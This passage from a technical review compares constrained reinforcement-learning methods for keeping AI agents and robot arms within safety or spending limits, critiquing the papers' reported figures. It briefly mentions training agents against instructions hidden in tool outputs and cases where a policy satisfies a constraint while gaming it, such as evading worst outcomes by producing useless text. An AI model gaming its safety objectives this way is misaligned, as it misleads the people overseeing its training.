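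$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q_\alpha} (R_i - \hat q_\alpha)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

where $\hat q_\alpha$ is the return at the edge of the worst share. With 256 trajectories and $\alpha = 0.05$, about 13 contribute, and the rest of the batch is wasted. The factor $R_i - \hat q_\alpha$ is also never positive, so the update can only make trajectories less likely and never reinforces a success. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start from a model fine-tuned on good examples, train on whole batches at first, and narrow to the worst trajectories gradually.

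They tested whether GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J could continue film reviews positively and internet comments without toxicity. In their GPT-2 plots for reviews and one set of comments, the method beat ordinary RLHF, most clearly on the riskiest prompts. One sample also shows how a model can avoid the worst outcomes without doing anything useful. Given a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, the model added that the acting "was fantastic and I loved".

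### Comparing whole cost distributions

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the new policy's costs with a reference model's at every quantile. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of responses do not exceed. If $Q_\theta(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$, the reference model's costs have first-order stochastic dominance over the new policy's, which means that high costs are never more likely under the new policy. Their method, RAD, approximates this with the constraint

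$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q)\big)_+\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

The weights $w$ set how much each quantile counts. Putting all the weight on the top tenth corresponds to CVaR. The trainer estimates the quantiles from sampled responses, differentiates the integral using a smoothed optimal-transport calculation, and adjusts a multiplier as usual.

The integral adds up improvements but leaves out quantiles where the new policy is worse. Suppose the reference model's costs are 0 for 95% of responses and 20 for the rest, and the new policy's costs are −12 and 100 in the same proportions. With equal weights the integral is $0.95 \times 12 = 11.4$, which satisfies $\kappa = 10$ even though the worst responses became five times as costly. The average fell by only 7.4, so a requirement to lower the average by 10 would have rejected this policy. Any policy that lowers the average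 by $\kappa$ also satisfies the equal-weight constraint, so the equal-weight constraint is looser than the average constraint it replaces. Chittepu and colleagues note that the integral alone doesn't guarantee dominance, and expect the omitted part to shrink towards zero during training. Limiting that part directly would enforce dominance.

The RAD experiments used seven sets of weights to train Qwen2.5-3B, with three seeds each. The cost model classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 97% for the CVaR weights, 92% for equal weights and 88% for weights concentrated around one quantile. So the paper's statement that RAD models are consistently safer is not true of every version. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had lower costs in the tail but a higher average cost and less helpful responses, as expected from a limit on the tail. On HarmBench, an unseen set of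 harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini preferred the CVaR version 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF 24.9%, a difference well within the variation between seeds.

For a 0-or-1 cost, dominance only means the violation rate is no higher than the reference model's. This gives no protection if the reference model already deletes files freely.

### Reward only for runs within the limit

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, pay a trajectory its reward only if its own total cost is within the limit $\alpha^*$:

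$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\cdot \mathbf{1}[C(\tau) \le \alpha^*]\big]$$

When the limit applies to each run instead of the average, a low-cost run can no longer offset a high-cost one. If the cost is either 0 or 1 and the limit is zero, this per-run limit is the same as the veto, so it also gives no training signal unless a run succeeds safely, and it sets no maximum on the violation rate.

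Tzannetos and colleagues address the missing signal with a curriculum. Before each update, the trainer samples several attempts at the task and uses binary search to find the strictest limit, no tighter than $\alpha^*$, at which the average reward reaches a chosen level. Suppose four of eight clean-up attempts succeed, with 1, 3, 6 and 10 unauthorised deletions, and the chosen level is 0.25. The temporary limit is 3, because two of the eight attempts succeed within that limit and earn a reward. As the agent improves, the limit tightens towards zero.

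The method suits its main language-model test, in which models learned to solve mathematics problems in fewer tokens. Over 400,000 training episodes, one answer shrank from a paragraph to a single line of arithmetic. Used for safety limits, the curriculum would reward violations early in training, so the agent should practise on a simulated folder. The agent might also learn habits that the later, stricter limits have to remove.

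### Why training does not forbid an action

All of these methods change how likely the agent is to take an action, but a language model that samples its tokens still gives some probability to almost every command. A held-out test can show that the violation rate is small. Even a rate of 0.1%, however, allows 100 violations in 100,000 tasks.

A run-time permission check is software between the model and its tools that inspects each call and refuses to execute those that break a rule. If every deletion needs the owner's recorded approval, a deletion without approval fails however likely the model was to attempt it, and the rule still applies after the tasks or the weights change. The check depends on accurate records and has to cover every route to the same effect, including a script that deletes files indirectly. It can't enforce rules that software can't evaluate, such as a ban on misleading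 emails, so for those a designer still has to rely on training and measured violation rates.

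## What has been tested on agents that act

Much of the evidence on constrained training for agents that act comes from robots, partly because a simulator can detect every collision. Other studies limit how much a language-model agent spends. Collisions and spending are both easier to measure than a leaked document or an unauthorised deletion.

### Robot arms that must avoid obstacles

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. SafeVLA, a method from 2025, trains such a model to maximise task reward while keeping several safety costs within their budgets. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the method also includes defining unsafe events, deliberately provoking them, turning them into costs and testing the model in varied scenes. Provoking unsafe events gives the model violations to learn from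 during training.

*SafeDojo* (2026) compares SafeVLA with several other methods on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm works among obstacles. Level I places the obstacles near the target object, and Level II places them farther away but in the arm's path. None of the methods used Level II for training. All of them started from the same model, which had been fine-tuned on collision-free demonstrations. A safe success means that the robot completed the task without a collision.

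| Method | Success, Level I | Safe success, Level I | Success, Level II | Safe success, Level II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| PPO, task reward only | 54.1% | 39.9% | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| WMPO, imagined training, no constraint | 60.6% | 44.9% | 55.8% | 46.1% |
| SafeDojo, imagined training, constraint | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |
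| AEGIS, run-time filter | 32.4% | 28.5% | 33.1% | 30.5% |

The comparison between PPO and SafeVLA is the most direct test of a constraint. SafeVLA's safe success rate was five to six percentage points higher than PPO's at both levels, and its task success was no lower. Judging by the published rates, each level had about 800 test runs, so the standard error of each difference would be about 2.5 points. An improvement of this size at one level could be due to chance, but that is less likely when it appears at both.

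SafeDojo trains the policy inside a video model that predicts what the camera would show after each movement, so policy training causes no real collisions. One network scores the predicted frames for task success, and another predicts the probability of contact at each step. Training uses GRPO with groups of 16, separate normalisation and a learned multiplier, much like Constrained GRPO.

SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA at Level I comes from completing more tasks. About 83% of each method's successes were free of collisions, compared with 74% for PPO and WMPO. SafeDojo completed the task but had a collision in 11.3% of its runs, compared with 9.3% for SafeVLA. These figures leave out collisions in failed runs. At Level II, SafeDojo's lead in safe success almost disappeared, while SafeVLA kept its advantage over PPO.

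The researchers also tested SafeDojo on a real robot arm with five tasks. It completed 76% of runs and did so safely in 70%. These were the best averages of the methods they tried, but they caution that the number of trials was modest.

### A loose collision budget

SafeDojo's cost for a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest predicted contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. If the arm touches an obstacle for three steps, and the network predicts contact with probability 1 at those steps and 0 at all others, the cost is $3/16 \approx 0.19$. A policy that briefly hit something in every run could therefore stay within budget.

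The final policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the budget. At that cost, each update lowers the multiplier by about 0.005, so a multiplier that starts at 0.2 would reach zero after 40 updates. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and the multiplier's starting value had a large effect. The next table gives results for one Level I task.

| Multiplier | Success | Safe success |
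|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.1 | 46% | 38% |
| Starts at 0.2 | 74% | 58% |
| Starts at 0.3 | 60% | 48% |
| Starts at 0.3, no updates | 68% | 46% |
| Starts at 0.6 | 36% | 26% |

Removing the contact predictor lowered safe success from 48% to 38%, so the cost signal was clearly useful. There is little evidence that adjusting its weight during training helped, since updating the multiplier raised safe success by only two points. Starting the multiplier at 0.2 instead of 0.3 raised it by ten. SafeDojo starts at 0.2, which was the best value on a task that is also in the benchmark, so tuning may explain part of its lead.

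The contact predictor had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.97, so it ranks risky steps well, but its average prediction may still be inaccurate. The researchers acknowledge that keeping predicted cost within the budget doesn't establish that the robot meets the original constraint in deployment.

### Filters and recovery instead of a penalty

*VLSA* (2025) argues that constrained training of SafeVLA's kind makes safety a soft objective and does not enforce any boundary when the robot runs. Its alternative, AEGIS, checks each movement against a geometric rule and changes unsafe ones. In the SafeDojo comparison, 88% of AEGIS's successes at Level I were free of collisions, the highest share of any method in the table. But AEGIS reduced task success so much that the robot completed fewer tasks safely with it than without it.

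The developers of a competing method ran that test, and they also note that such filters need precise geometry and camera calibration. Still, a permission check on tool calls could have a similar problem, because an agent that never trained with the check may keep proposing blocked calls until it runs out of steps.

*ShieldVLA* (2026) also argues that the usual Lagrangian penalty often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. It trains a critic to estimate the region from which the robot can still stay safe. Training maximises reward well inside this region and favours recovery near unsafe states. A vision-language model scores safety against a rubric, so nobody has to label the cost of each step by hand. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reports 57% lower cumulative cost on average and a success rate 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's.

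Recovery would work differently for an agent with tools. A camera shows a robot arm gradually approaching an obstacle, but a clean-up agent can go from harmless actions to an irreversible one in a single command. Its history may contain no warning unless it has checked who owns the files.

### A reliability constraint on a model router

An agent's designer can also minimise spending subject to a constraint on reliability. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (Si, Jang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a system that answers questions with two language models. A cheap model writes an answer, and GPT-4o marks it right or wrong and generates a correction. A small neural network then accepts one of the two answers or starts another round, up to a total of four. The experiment trains only this small network, so it tests constrained choices between models rather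 than constrained training of a language model.

CCPO combines constrained policy optimization with conformal prediction, a technique for producing sets of answers that contain the right one at a stated rate. The network assigns a probability to each of its three actions, and the system takes every action whose probability is above a threshold, so it can return several answers. Si and colleagues set the threshold after training, using 200 held-out questions.

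The constraint requires 90% coverage. A question counts as covered if the returned set contains the right answer, or if no sequence of actions would have produced that answer. The baseline in the table is ordinary CPO training followed by the same kind of calibration. The costs cover 200 test questions and exclude the cheap model's computation.

| Benchmark and cheap model | CPO cost | CPO coverage | CCPO cost | CCPO coverage |
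|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-2-7B | 7.8¢ | 90.5% | 6.6¢ | 90.2% |
| HotpotQA, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 8.0¢ | 93.2% | 7.1¢ | 90.1% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | 22.3¢ | 90.2% | 7.9¢ | 92.0% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-3.2-3B | 12.1¢ | 91.7% | 10.8¢ | 90.1% |

CCPO cut costs by 11% to 16% in three settings and by 64% in the fourth, although the paper's headline figure is "up to 30%". Uncalibrated CPO cost even less in three of the four settings, but its coverage was only 70% to 86%.

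The coverage guarantee comes from the final calibration. During training, Si and colleagues replace true coverage with an upper bound on it and require the bound to reach 90%. Because true coverage can be lower than the bound, meeting this constraint does not guarantee 90% coverage.

Coverage would also be a poor safety measure for an agent that acts. CCPO returned between two and three answers per question on average, and a person can choose among them. An agent that executes three commands because one of them is probably safe does not meet any useful safety limit, since the other two could be unsafe.

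### Learned prices for overspending

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* is closer to the problem of a tool-using language model under a constraint. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent does everyday digital tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps. Each run had a limit on turns, app calls or generated tokens, and the agent could see its total and remaining allowance at every turn. They also used BabyAI, a text-based gridworld.

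The constraint limits the share of runs that overspend at each allowance. All the rewards below use unscaled advantages, so a learned multiplier keeps its effect. $R$ is 1 for success, and $\lambda$ is the effective penalty learned for that allowance. The last column shows how many percentage points a method's rate of success within the limit fell below the best method's at each allowance, on average.

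| Reward | Score if the agent overspends | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | The run stops at the limit | 7.56 |
| Veto | 0 | 3.33 |
| Fixed negative score | −1 | 6.00 |
| Learned multiplier | $R - \lambda$, with $\lambda$ at most 1 | 7.46 |
| Learned multiplier plus size penalty | $R - \lambda$, minus up to 0.5 for the amount overspent, with $\lambda$ at most 0.5 | 2.92 |

The learned multiplier alone did much worse than a veto, the opposite of the result in simulated driving. The measure favours the veto, which rewards exactly what is measured: success within the limit. The multiplier also gives no information when all attempts in a group overspend, because they all get the same penalty. An added penalty for the amount overspent still distinguishes small excesses from large ones, which probably explains much of its advantage. Most methods had only one training run, and because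 $\lambda$ is capped, training may not reach the target rate of overspending.

The fixed negative score generally kept the most runs within the limit but led to fewer successes. The researchers suggest that it makes the agent hesitant near the limit. This trade-off may be worthwhile for an agent that handles irreplaceable files.

The veto also beat the cut-off, even though both reward only success within the limit. The veto lets a run continue after the agent exceeds the limit, so training can discourage what the agent does next, whereas the cut-off ends the run there. A permission check that stops every unsafe run during training would likewise prevent the agent from learning from later steps. But trainers can let unsafe runs continue only if the tools are simulated.

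Some agents also adapted to a tighter turn limit by making more calls per turn, which could work against a safety limit. Agents trained on three of the better-performing rewards made about 1.9 app calls per turn when they had ten turns and 1.5 to 1.6 when they had 32. An agent trained only on task success made about one in either case. The prompt had advised agents to combine calls. In BabyAI, combining moves means acting without seeing the intermediate results. A clean-up agent with few turns would have a similar reason to delete many files with one script instead of checking who owns them first.

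No method kept every run within its limit, and the researchers say a strict limit still requires a cut-off in deployment. They also say that Kimi K3's developers train a separate version for each level of effort, with a fixed penalty for exceeding its spending limit, and then combine the versions into one model, and that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's developers use a spending penalty that grows from the first action. These descriptions don't cover how either developer weights safety when training agents.

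### Spending limits without constrained training

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* against training agents for this problem, because tools and prices change and a trained agent would need frequent, expensive retraining. Their method, INTENT, leaves the agent's weights unchanged and checks each tool call before it runs.

INTENT uses a separate language model to simulate the rest of the agent's plan as if every call worked. For each call $k$, it also estimates the probability $\rho_k$ that the call gives the agent what it wants. If the agent keeps retrying until it succeeds, a call with price $c_k$ has an expected cost of $c_k/\rho_k$. With remaining budget $B$, INTENT allows the next call if the agent can afford it and

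$$\gamma \sum_k \frac{c_k}{\rho_k} \le B$$

where $\gamma$ sets how cautious the check is. Suppose the agent has 40 units left and plans a call that costs 10 and works half the time, followed by one that costs 16 and works 80% of the time. The expected total is $20 + 20 = 40$, so INTENT allows the first call at $\gamma = 1$ but rejects it at $\gamma = 1.2$. After a rejection, the agent sees the simulated plan and tries again.

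Liu and colleagues tested INTENT on 765 tasks from StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark, with randomly assigned prices from 5 to 50 and a budget of 50.

| Control | GPT-4.1 mini, solved | GPT-4.1 mini, within budget | GPT-5 nano, solved | GPT-5 nano, within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price information | 19.1% | 34.5% | 18.1% | 24.7% |
| Prices and spending in the prompt | 30.9% | 67.2% | 48.5% | 87.6% |
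| Best earlier enforcement method | 53.0% | 100% | 57.7% | 100% |
| INTENT | 63.8% | 100% | 76.0% | 100% |

Telling the agents about the budget helped, but GPT-4.1 mini still exceeded it in a third of tasks. INTENT always stayed within budget, and this doesn't depend on accurate predictions, because it blocks any call the agent can't afford. The predictions help the agent avoid plans that would use up its money too early, but they also raise token use to 1.7 to 2.4 times that of an agent without price information.

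The experiment doesn't show that planning works better than constrained training, because none of the baselines trained the agent under a budget. The AppWorld results partly address the objection about retraining, since those agents adapted to unseen allowances and to a new benchmark of personal-assistant tasks. But each turn always used one unit of the allowance, so the agents didn't have to adapt to changing prices.

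### Safety training for agents with tools

SafeSearch, ToolHazard-Align and RUBAS train tool-using language models for safety with gates, fixed penalties and weights. None of them adjusts a multiplier to keep a violation rate within a budget.

*CoDeL* (2026) trains agents to resist instructions hidden in tool outputs. It keeps three reward terms separate, one of which prevents the agent from maximising its safety score by abandoning the user's task. Training uses GDPO, so a trainer could apply a learned multiplier to the safety term, although GDPO's final normalisation over the batch might weaken the multiplier's effect.

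It is hard to find published work that trains a tool-using language model with a learned multiplier on data leaks, destructive commands or obedience to injected instructions, though some may exist, since researchers publish on agents very quickly. The AppWorld experiment could become such a test if its overspending check were replaced with a program that detects unauthorised actions. The tasks, the advantage and the dual update could stay the same.

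### Limits on transfer to emails, files and payments

**Rare violations.** The AppWorld experiments used training allowances set at percentiles of an ordinary trained agent's spending, which that agent would exceed in about 58% of runs on average. On SafeLIBERO's Level I, at least 13% of the starting model's runs involved a collision. At a 13% rate, about 89% of groups of 16 runs would contain a collision. If an agent makes unauthorised deletions in 1% of runs, only about 15% of groups of that size would contain one.

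SafeDojo also used 750 collision trajectories to train the models for each set of four tasks. At a violation rate of 1%, collecting that many would take about 75,000 runs. Trainers can provoke violations, as SafeVLA does, but the resulting violation rate doesn't reflect ordinary use. They would need to measure the rate on a separate, representative sample of tasks to compare it with the budget.

A robotics simulator can reset a scene after a collision, and contact follows the same physics each time. A simulated email service can also reset, but it doesn't show what a real recipient would do with a confidential file. Attackers may also change their injected instructions in response to the agent's training. Even in robotics, moving the obstacles almost eliminated SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA.

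**Judged harm.** A program can count turns and payments exactly, so overspending can be checked precisely against a 5% limit. The agent can also see how much it has left. Whether an email discloses too much is often a matter of judgement, and if the judge overestimates or underestimates harm on average, the effective limit is stricter or looser than the one set. The agent may also never learn that it made a mistake, in which case it can't adjust during the run.

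**Conflicts with the task.** SafeDojo notes that collisions in its tasks can block the arm, loosen its grip or move its target object. Avoiding collisions therefore helps the robot finish, which may be why SafeVLA improved safety without lowering task success. In the clean-up task, by contrast, deleting a colleague's dataset frees the space the user asked for, so an agent that stops deleting such data will complete fewer tasks unless it finds another way to free space.
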